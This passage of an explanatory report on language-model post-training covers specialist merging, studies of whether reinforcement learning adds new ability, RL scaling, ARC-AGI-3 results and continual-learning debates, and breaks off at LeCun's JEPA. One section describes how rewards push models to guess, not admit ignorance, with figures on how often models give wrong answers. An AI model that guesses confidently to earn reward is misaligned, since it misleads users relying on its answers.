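By 2026, several developers were training separate specialist models and then combining them. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding and tool use, each with demonstrations and then GRPO. It merged them by on-policy distillation, in which a single student model writes its own answers and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of the relevant specialist. The student gets detailed feedback on every token, whereas GRPO gives a model one number for the whole answer. K2-Horizon's developers instead combined their specialists' weights directly, which took a few minutes and kept most of what each specialist had gained.

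Zhipu trained GLM-5 first on reasoning, then on agent tasks and then on general conversation. Training for a new goal can weaken skills learned earlier, so in a final stage Zhipu used earlier versions of the model as teachers to restore those skills.

Developers now also use rewards to train models on tasks that no simple program can check. For such tasks, DeepSeek-V4 itself grades answers against written criteria, and DeepSeek also uses reinforcement learning to improve the model's grading. Zhipu combines three kinds of reward for general conversation: fixed rules, which are precise but cover only a few qualities; networks that output a score, which are efficient but easier to exploit; and language models acting as judges, which are harder to exploit but less consistent.

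Training tasks have become longer and more varied too. R1-Zero's answers could contain at most 65,536 tokens, while *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on agent tasks of up to a million tokens. The training software saves the state of unfinished attempts. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to text and images together. Its model can also split a task among several agents that work at the same time.

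Reinforcement learning can still be a small part of training. For the largest K2-Horizon model, training after mid-training took 13.3 days, with 4.7 spent on reinforcement learning and 8.6 on further training on demonstrations.

### What can change after release

Because the weights normally stay fixed after release, an ordinary conversation does not update the model, even if the user corrects it. What a system can retain depends on where the information is:

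| Place | What it holds | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Knowledge and skills from training | Only when someone trains the model again |
| Context | The instructions, conversation, tool results and reasoning that the model receives as input | With every new token, until the session ends or the software removes something |
| External memory | Notes, files and databases | Whenever the agent or a person edits them |

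For example, if an agent discovers that a company's tests fail unless a certain database is running, it can use that fact for the rest of the session. It can use the fact in later sessions only if the software puts a saved note back into the context, and other companies' copies of the model don't receive it.

The context is limited even within a session. DeepSeek-V4 can take in a million tokens, but the software around a model also determines what stays in the context. When DeepSeek-V4 uses tools, the software keeps all its earlier reasoning. In ordinary conversation, the software deletes the reasoning from previous turns whenever the user sends a new message, leaving only the messages.

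Users can still affect later models. Most of the prompts that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT came from customers trying out earlier versions. But the developer has to collect such data, choose what to use and run the training again. One of the main disputes about language models is whether a system that learns this way can match a person who learns on the job.

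## What reinforcement learning adds and how far it carries over

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score by giving it an ability it lacked, or by making it use an existing ability more often. The difference matters for whether language models will lead to AGI, because if this training only brings out what a model learned in pretraining, more of it will make the model more dependable but won't take it beyond what pretraining made possible.

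### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers usually try to separate the two effects by letting a model attempt each problem many times. They measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 5% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 5% but a pass@64 of about 96%. If training raised its pass@1 to 90%, an ordinary single-attempt test would show a large improvement, even though the untrained model already found the answer within 64 attempts almost every time.

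Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. Every answer in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once. Researchers therefore have to read some of the reasoning as well as check the answers, or use programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

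Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the largest base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. A 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

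The gap widened as training went on. These are the results for another 7-billion-weight model, on the problems it trained on and on new ones from the same collection:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
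| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The last 150 steps added nine points to pass@1 on the training problems but only about one point on the new ones. The model could also no longer find some solutions it once could. Its answers had become less varied, which explains part of the loss. But when Yue and colleagues made a trained model's output random enough to match its base model's variety, it still scored below the base model at large k.

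Later experiments mostly agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved each one within 64 attempts.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from and divided the change in pass@1 into three parts. "Finishing" is the gain from answering before the token limit runs out. "Reliability" is the gain from being right more often after finishing. "Reach" covers problems that the base model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus those that only the base model could solve. At the token limits used in training, the average gains on physics problems were 1.7 points from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from reach. Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 physics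 problems that only a trained model had solved, by generating more answers or reading the existing ones, and the finding held for just 3.5% of them.

The changes behind these gains can be very small. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a base model and its trained version together on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote the answer, but when the two models' top-ranked next tokens differed, the software used the trained model's token. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way raised the base model's pass@1 from 10% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, produced about a third of the full gain by itself. The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety, and with 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

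### When training goes beyond the base model

The best-known contrary result is from ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project that trained a model of 1.5 billion weights on logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. Training ran for about 2,000 steps, which was unusually long at the time. The researchers reported that the trained model solved some problems the base model never solved, however many attempts it made, and that the gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. Yang tested a later version, ProRL v2, on physics and found that when answers were limited to about 8,000 tokens, as in training, the whole gain came from finishing within the limit. This weakens the case for ProRL in physics, but doesn't settle whether the training taught the model to solve new kinds of logic puzzle.

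Nobody knows exactly what commercial or open base models were trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this difficulty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) by pretraining small models from scratch on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning on similar problems raised pass@1 but not pass@128. When they trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could only sometimes solve, pass@128 also rose, by up to 42%. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training directly on the hardest problems worked much less well, because the model had too few successes to learn from.

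This may explain much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues mostly used standard mathematics and code problems, which pretraining already covers heavily, so reinforcement learning could add little except reliability. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning did extend models' abilities in Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The trained models could solve longer problems and combine familiar operations in unfamiliar patterns.

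*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) presents a formal argument that this kind of training can make no progress if the base model can't produce any correct answers. The argument is valid, but a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability, however small, and training changes those probabilities. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will find the solution about once in ten billion attempts, so no practical test would detect the ability. If training on easier problems then raises the rate for each step to 90%, the model will succeed on about 35% of attempts. The ability to solve the problem is then new for practical purposes, even though the base model could already produce every step.

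A little outside help can also teach a model to solve problems it never solves on its own. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave each model 256 attempts at every problem to find the limit of its ability. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near that limit, trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions, and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while reinforcement learning without the worked solutions lowered it by 0.5 points. However, some of the new ideas come from the teacher, so a developer who already has the strongest model would need human experts to write the solutions, or would have to rely on chains of easier problems.

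### How much a reward teaches

A pass-or-fail reward carries very little information. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its result provides on average this many bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail reward gives the model at most 1 bit of information on average when the chance of success is 50%, and only 0.08 bits when it is 1%. If the attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the model gets at most a ten-thousandth of a bit for each token it writes. In pretraining, the model learns from every token separately, and Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the maximum at 16 bits per token early on and a few bits later. The difference is a factor of tens of thousands, and it grows as developers train agents on longer tasks.

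Some bits are more useful than others, though. Many of the bits in ordinary text concern spelling, names and phrasing, while the one bit from a reward is about whether the answer was right. So the comparison explains why reinforcement learning needs so much computation, but we can't use it to predict how much a model will improve.

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) uses OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning models to compare the gains from more reinforcement learning with the gains from more computation when answering. Giving o1 100 times as much computation when answering raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart that included the next model, o3, fitted this estimate, with the score rising from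 26% to 88% as training increased about 10,000 times.

These gains were cheap at first because companies were spending so little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, from 1% to 10% of the cost of pretraining, raises the total cost of training by only 9%. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. In October 2025, Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point. He expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase. After that, he thought most progress from this method would have to come from letting models reason for longer, which costs companies more every time someone uses the model.

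Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the returns directly, in experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They found that a model's success rate R follows an S-shaped curve as the training computation C grows:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

The terms have the following meanings:

- R₀ is the success rate at the start.
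- A is the ceiling, which the success rate approaches but never passes.
- M is the amount of computation that produces half of the possible gain.
- B controls how steeply the curve rises.

If B is 1, the model has made 50% of its possible gain when C equals M, 91% at ten times M and 99% at a hundred times M. The last tenfold increase therefore adds only about 8 percentage points. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

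The ceiling depends on how developers train. Doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, a larger improvement than any amount of extra computation could have produced with the old settings. A bigger model helped even more. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) reports that the larger of two models in the experiments overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. Each curve describes only one model and one collection of problems, so a flat curve is a reason to change the model, the method or the problems. It doesn't mean that reinforcement learning can't improve results further.

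Large improvements continued in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the September model to work on both pretraining and reinforcement learning but gives no breakdown, so it can't confirm or refute Ord's estimate of how much improvement reinforcement learning produces on its own. Ord assumed that methods would stay about as efficient as they were, but experiments by Khatri and colleagues suggest that a better base model or training recipe can change the returns a great deal. Progress can continue after the cheap increases in training have run out, as long as developers keep finding such improvements.

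### From mathematics to physics

Nearly all the models Yang tested had trained on competition mathematics, and physics made up at most about 1% of the data for almost every model whose developers disclosed the mix. Still, in all 16 cases where the base model already had enough tokens to finish, the trained model was more reliable on physics, by an average of 3.2 points. The average gain on recent competition mathematics was about 8 points, though for a slightly different group of models. On these figures, some of the improvement carries over to physics, but less than half.

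Transfer also depends on what the model saw in pretraining, though slight exposure can be enough. In another experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue set the same arithmetic in two contexts, as one might write the same sum about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Half of the reinforcement learning used the second context. If that context had made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, the model still failed to apply its skills there. If it had made up 1%, even with only the simplest problems, the model learned to solve the hardest ones in that context.

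### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a more demanding test of transfer because it is meant to contain nothing a model could have practised. It is a collection of small games played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, with no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, but gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

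The score rewards learning with few actions. For each level, the number of actions a typical successful person needs is divided by the number the AI needs, and the result is squared. If a person takes 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the AI gets (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%. Later levels count for more. The Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two out of ten testers completed each one. An average person would score much lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates 48% for the average tester on the easier public games.

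When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored under 1%. Eight months later, a model had a perfect score:

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3%, on public games only |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

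The 100% appears in ARC Prize's table of results, and Mowshowitz quotes the organisation's 70.3% in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The two setups differ in what they keep from earlier turns. In July, the standard software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the software dropped the oldest part. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. In the comparison for Astra, the standard setup let the model carry forward notes it selected, while the adapted one again kept its reasoning and summarised long histories.

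Neither change gives the model a hint about any game, and people taking the test remember their own thoughts too. The adapted score therefore fairly measures what Astra can do as a product. Earlier researchers had given models more questionable help by writing software with strategies for particular games. With one such program, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. The standard setup still matters because it applies the same conditions to every company's models, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under it.

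ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, so it didn't win by trying everything. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here. Long private reasoning also doesn't seem to have been essential, since Astra scored 96.7% in the same setup with reasoning effort set to "none", although that run cost more than the one at high effort. On this test at least, the improvement came mostly from a better model with a better memory, contrary to what Ord had led one to expect.

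The score measures efficiency in actions, but not the cost of a run or how much a model practised before the test. The run at maximum effort cost about $17,300 for 55 games, or roughly $315 a game, while a human tester cost about $13. The Foundation suspects that developers had trained models, intentionally or not, on large numbers of puzzles resembling its two earlier tests. It designed the private games of ARC-AGI-3 to differ from the public ones, which makes such training harder, but outsiders can't rule out that Astra had practised on many other invented games.

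Other models' results suggest that skill at one kind of puzzle doesn't necessarily carry over to another. ARC-AGI-2 asks a model to infer a rule from examples shown as static pictures, while ARC-AGI-3 makes it find the examples by acting. In ARC Prize's table, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the first and 5.81% on the second.

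ARC Prize considers Astra's result a major milestone but warns that a perfect score is not proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Someone starting a new job may have to deal with customers who change their minds, and may wait months to learn whether a decision was right.

### Where no program can check the answer

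At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation proposed that reasoning models could automate any field where the base model has enough knowledge and exact feedback is available. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions. Astra's success weakens the case for the first condition, because the games require almost no knowledge of any field. The second has more support. While AI systems were proving open conjectures, METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful, and designing evaluations offers no exact feedback.

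Even when answers are checkable, a model improves at what developers reward, which may leave out something important. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so training favours guessing over admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 50%. If it loses 3 points, the chance must be above 75%.

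Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the company calculates the share where the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

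Of these four models, the one with the perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 guessed the most. The companies' models differ in many other ways, so the figures don't show that reinforcement learning caused the guessing. But skill at solving problems can evidently improve without an equal improvement in recognizing when not to answer. Google's low rates suggest that developers can fix this fault within the present method, though a low rate is less useful if a model gets it by declining questions it could have answered.

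Good judgement about a company's strategy or a research proposal is much harder to reward. Experts disagree, results arrive late, and a model acting as judge may miss the same errors as the model it is grading. Developers can still use such judges, and some habits models learn from mathematics, such as checking a step before relying on it, are useful almost everywhere. But the gains were already much smaller in physics than in mathematics, even though physics problems also have definite answers.

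For now, developers seem to get broad ability mostly by training on a broad range of tasks, and only partly by training on a few whose gains carry over to others. If developers can build good tasks and reliable grading for most occupations, this approach could eventually meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which doesn't consider how a system learned its work. It would be a poor way to meet Chollet's definition, under which a system should need little preparation for a new skill. ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence so far that models are also getting better at learning with little preparation, but only for games that a person can learn in a few minutes.

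## Learning from experience, the ability most often said to be missing

Most jobs take months to learn, and a language model normally loses what it learned in a session once the session ends. Many critics think this is the main difference between language models and AGI. Their objection applies to current methods, not to software in general, because a program can change its own weights as it works. The hard part is making changes that are useful, need little practice and don't damage what the network has already learned.

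Continual learning means learning from one's own experience after deployment and retaining it, without forgetting earlier skills. Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A system can have one without the other. A spam filter that updates every night from millions of reported messages learns continually but inefficiently. A language model that picks up an invented card game from two examples in its prompt learns efficiently, but it doesn't retain the game once the prompt is gone.

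### Six months of corrections

Suppose an insurance company hires a new claims handler and installs a language model on the same day. A supervisor corrects each of them once a day for six months, or about 125 working days. By the end the employee rarely needs correcting, even on claims unlike any the supervisor has discussed, because he has worked out what she cares about. The model has several ways to keep up:

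- **A long context:** The software keeps everything in the model's input. If a day's work produces 200,000 tokens, six months produce 25 million, and a context of a million tokens holds only the last five days.
- **Stored notes:** The software saves each correction and shows it to the model every morning. At 100 words each, all 125 fit easily. But notes contain only what someone put into words, and the model has to recognise which ones apply.
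- **Periodic retraining:** The developer collects records from many customers and trains a new version every few months. Monday's correction has no effect until then, and the developer may leave it out.
- **Continual learning:** Monday's correction improves the model's work on Tuesday, including on claims that look different, and the improvement lasts.

On day 126 the supervisor could give both of them two batches of claims, one with new kinds of claim that no correction had mentioned and one with routine claims that both could handle on the first day. Better results on the new kinds would show learning, worse results on the routine ones would show forgetting, and the number of corrections each had needed would measure sample efficiency. The definition of continual learning doesn't say where a system has to store what it learns, so a model that passed this test using notes would count. Long-term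 memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero, is a necessary part of the ability but not all of it.

### How much language a child hears

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, compares how much language people and models learn from in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. On these figures, models train on at least 50,000 times as many tokens as a person takes in, and perhaps a million times as many.

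Research on children gives an even lower figure. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for training language models on small amounts of text, estimate that children hear less than 100 million words by the age of 13, based on recordings in which children heard about 2 to 7 million words a year. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 17 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many.

These ratios compare the amount of text read, but not the skill gained from it. Sample efficiency is about how much data it takes to reach the same level of skill, and nobody who has read 200 million tokens can answer questions about law, chemistry and medieval history in dozens of languages. In the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, the winning model did better on the contest's language tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Grammar evidently doesn't require that much text, so much of the extra must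 go towards knowledge and other skills.

Patel makes a better argument by comparing how people and models learn new skills after a general education. An educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred teachers, but to teach a model each new skill, developers hire many experts to write examples and grading criteria. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model may attempt it hundreds of times during reinforcement learning.

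Patel also answers three objections to the comparison. One is that evolution gave people a head start equivalent to pretraining. He replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. It has about 3 billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, while leading models take up terabytes. Evolution could still have supplied an excellent learning rule, but that would only explain why people have the advantage.

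Another objection is that children also see, hear and touch things, which might add tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Patel points out that blind and deaf people are just as intelligent with much less of this data. This shows that neither sight nor hearing is essential, but sensory data may still be useful, because people without one sense still learn from the others.

The third objection is that larger models learn more from the same amount of text, so a model as big as a brain might match human efficiency. Patel answers with a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to the results of many training runs in 2022:

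L = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

L is the model's loss, N is its number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model could avoid, and A and B are constants. The fitted exponents were about α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. If developers choose the model's size and the amount of data to get the lowest loss for a given amount of computation, the size term is 0.28 ÷ 0.34, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the size term. The data term could then grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the loss, so the model would need less data by a factor of:

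1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten. The formula describes one way of training networks to predict text, and a different learning rule could follow a different curve. But if the formula holds, larger models alone can't close a thousandfold gap, let alone a hundred-thousandfold one.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel also describes a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, comparing training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did, so much of the progress came from what models were trained on rather than from an improved ability to learn.

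### Patel's dilemma

In December 2025 Patel turned the lack of continual learning into an argument against expecting AGI soon from present methods. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes how companies build practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. His argument runs:

1. Either models will soon learn on the job as people do, or they won't.
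2. If they will, training them skill by skill in advance is pointless.
3. If they won't, AGI is not near.
4. Therefore nobody should both expect AGI soon and have high hopes for the present expansion of reinforcement learning.

Patel adds that the companies' spending suggests they don't expect models to learn on the job soon. If they did, they would have no reason to teach a model to make a consultant's slides.

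To show why learning on the job matters, Patel recalls a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been deciding whether dots on microscope slides were macrophages, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like them. The researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel thinks this misses what makes people valuable. A laboratory has its own way of preparing slides and hundreds of other small tasks, and it isn't worth building a training programme for each one.

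The second premise is the weakest. Medical school is useful even though surgeons also learn on the job. Training in advance makes sense when a skill is common, slow to learn or dangerous to practise on customers. It is also cheaper to teach a model to use a browser once than to have every copy learn separately. Patel accepts this for common tools but thinks people underestimate how many skills are specific to one company. In his later essay on data, he accepts that very inefficient training can still be profitable, because developers can spread its cost over billions of sessions. A company that expects models to be able to learn on the job in five years can therefore sensibly train them skill by skill now, so its spending is weak evidence of when it expects AGI.

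Skill-by-skill training could also lead to efficient learning indirectly, by producing an automated AI researcher that discovers how to achieve it. In December 2025 Patel called this "super implausible", because people have worked on the problem for decades and the automated researcher would lack a child's ability to learn. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had defended the idea in a reply to an earlier essay by Patel. He expected AI with superhuman coding ability to speed up research so much that flexible learning would follow within the year. Until then, he expected developers to retrain their models on records of real work every week, and eventually every day.

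Another reply is that a model with enough context and good notes doesn't need to change its weights. Patel compares writing prompts to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and leaving written advice for the next student. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, answers that a model can read hundreds of thousands of tokens of advice, look up far more and write tools for itself. The teacher can also reset the model to the same state and try again. When Patel complains that a coding model undid an optimisation after its context was shortened, Mowshowitz suggests explaining the optimisation in a code comment.

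This works well for facts and preferences that someone can write down. It works less well for judgement, such as sensing that a claim is suspicious before knowing why. Written examples can convey some of this judgement, since a model can imitate a style after reading a few paragraphs in it. But Mowshowitz admits he has no complete solution, and though he is confident that one is close, he is guessing.

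Copies of a model can also pool what they learn. If supervisors correct each of 1,000 copies once a day, the copies together get as many corrections in one day as an employee corrected at the same rate gets in about four years. Patel takes this idea seriously and describes a version he credits to Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, in which agents would do different jobs and send what they had learned to a central model, which would combine it in batches. Pooling can make up for low sample efficiency when many workplaces need the same skill. It doesn't help a model learn the habits of a single laboratory, and companies may refuse to share their records.

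The third premise depends on the definition of AGI. Patel uses the term to mean a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge work, which would be very hard without learning on the job. OpenAI's charter requires only "most" economically valuable work, so a system might qualify by practising enough common tasks in advance. The premise is false under the definition Chen and colleagues use, because they think models without lasting learning are already generally intelligent.

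### What Patel thinks now

Patel has changed his mind about when AGI will arrive, but not about what models lack. In December 2025 he expected AGI within "the next decade or two" and thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. By November 2026 he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He was impressed by how quickly AI had begun to solve open problems in mathematics, and he thinks AI research is similar because it also has clear measures of success.

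Eleven days later Patel repeated that the models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. For example, he says GPT-6 can solve a famous mathematical problem but can't replace his video editor. He now accepts the route to general intelligence that he had found so implausible, in which a system with narrow skills at AI research discovers the methods that make its successors general.

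He has therefore given up the conclusion of his dilemma. Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, agrees with him that AI will speed up experiments but doubts that faster experiments will produce a new kind of learner. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Lambert predicts that AI will do superhuman engineering within a few years, but he doesn't expect this to make models "dramatically different in nature".

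### What happens when developers update the weights

Updating a released model is technically simple, but it causes catastrophic forgetting. Many skills depend on the same weights, so a change that stores a new fact can disrupt existing skills. Developers avoid this in ordinary training by mixing all kinds of data, which is difficult when new experience arrives one day at a time.

Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta measured the effect in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They taught a model new facts, then tested it on general questions it could answer before. When they trained all the weights, its score on the old questions fell by 89%. With LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added weights, the score fell by 71%. They then tried a model with a large table of memory slots, only a few of which are active for any token, and updated just the slots that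 were active much more often for the new facts than for ordinary text. This model learned as many new facts as the others, and its score on the old questions fell by only 11%.

That experiment was about forgetting. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT, was about learning more from each text. Their system, SEAL, works as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and writes its own study material, such as a list of what the passage implies.
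2. Software trains a copy of the model on that material.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the kinds of study material that led to better answers more likely.

The model initially answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%, while adding study material from the untrained model raised it to 39.7%. Using reinforcement learning to improve the material raised the score to 47%. Better study material evidently helps a lot, but the model still got more than half the questions wrong, and it did worse on earlier passages as it learned new ones.

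Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than training on examples. *RL's Razor* (Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) found that, for the same gain on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's old abilities. A likely reason is that it reinforces answers the model already gives, so the weights need to change less. But small changes also add little knowledge. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, said in a September 2026 discussion that models trained on examples begin to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates. He said reinforcement learning protects those abilities but can't teach the model much that is new (summarised by 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远*).

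Some products already learn from use. The coding tool Cursor has a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and in 2025 the company began training it on whether users accepted the suggestions. It could release a new version within about two hours of collecting the data. One resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, O'Neill described a cycle of about five hours, with the company releasing the new version only if it does better on internal tests.

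This is very frequent retraining on one skill, with results pooled across all users. It would not help the insurance supervisor, whose corrections concern many skills at one company. O'Neill, Millidge and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took part in the same discussion, expect the interval between new models to shrink from months to days and then hours, at which point they would consider the problem solved. Shorter intervals reduce the delay, but a developer who updates a model every hour still has to prevent forgetting, and the model still has to learn from a few corrections instead of millions.

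### Sutton and Silver: learning from a stream of experience

Some researchers want to build learning from experience into the design from the start. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, argue that imitating people can't take AI much beyond what people know. They propose agents with four features:

- An agent's experience forms one continuous stream over months or years, not a series of separate conversations.
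- It acts and observes through computers, instruments and sensors as well as text.
- Its rewards come from measured results, such as a user's resting heart rate if the goal is fitness, not from a person's opinion of each answer.
- It plans with its own model of how the world responds, and its reasoning need not resemble human thought.

Sutton's best-known learning rule, temporal-difference learning, suits such a stream because the agent doesn't have to wait for a final result. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the future reward it expects in each situation s. After each step, it changes the estimate in proportion to this error:

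δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number up to 1, with lower values making distant rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 1 and an agent puts its chance of completing a sale at 0.6. It sends a careless e-mail and the estimate drops to 0.2. The error is −0.4, so the agent can learn at once that the e-mail was a mistake. GRPO gives every token the same credit or blame, and only after the whole attempt is over.

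Silver and Sutton's main example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs in a formal language. It then generated 100 million more by trying to prove statements and having a program check the results. In 2024 it helped reach the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is strong evidence that experience can take a system far beyond its examples, but only where a checker provides exact rewards. Today's language-model agents also learn from the results of their actions during training, so the proposal differs from current practice mainly in its lifelong stream of experience and its rewards from the wider world.

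Besides forgetting old tasks, a network that learns from a lifelong stream of experience can become worse at learning new ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024) trained a network on thousands of image-sorting tasks in succession. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler linear model. Regularly resetting a few of the least-used units largely prevented this decline. Sutton's design for a complete agent, OaK, depends on networks that can keep learning indefinitely, and he acknowledges that researchers don't yet have a reliable way to build them.

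### LeCun: predicting what matters

LeCun's complaint is that predicting text teaches a system little about the physical world, while predicting every pixel of a video wastes effort on details such as the movement of leaves. The Decoder contrasts this with the view of OpenAI's Brockman, who says the company has a "line of sight" to AGI through text models. LeCun proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder E, turns each image or video clip into a list of numbers. Another, the predictor P, uses the numbers for the present scene x and an action a to predict those for the next scene y. Training reduces this error:

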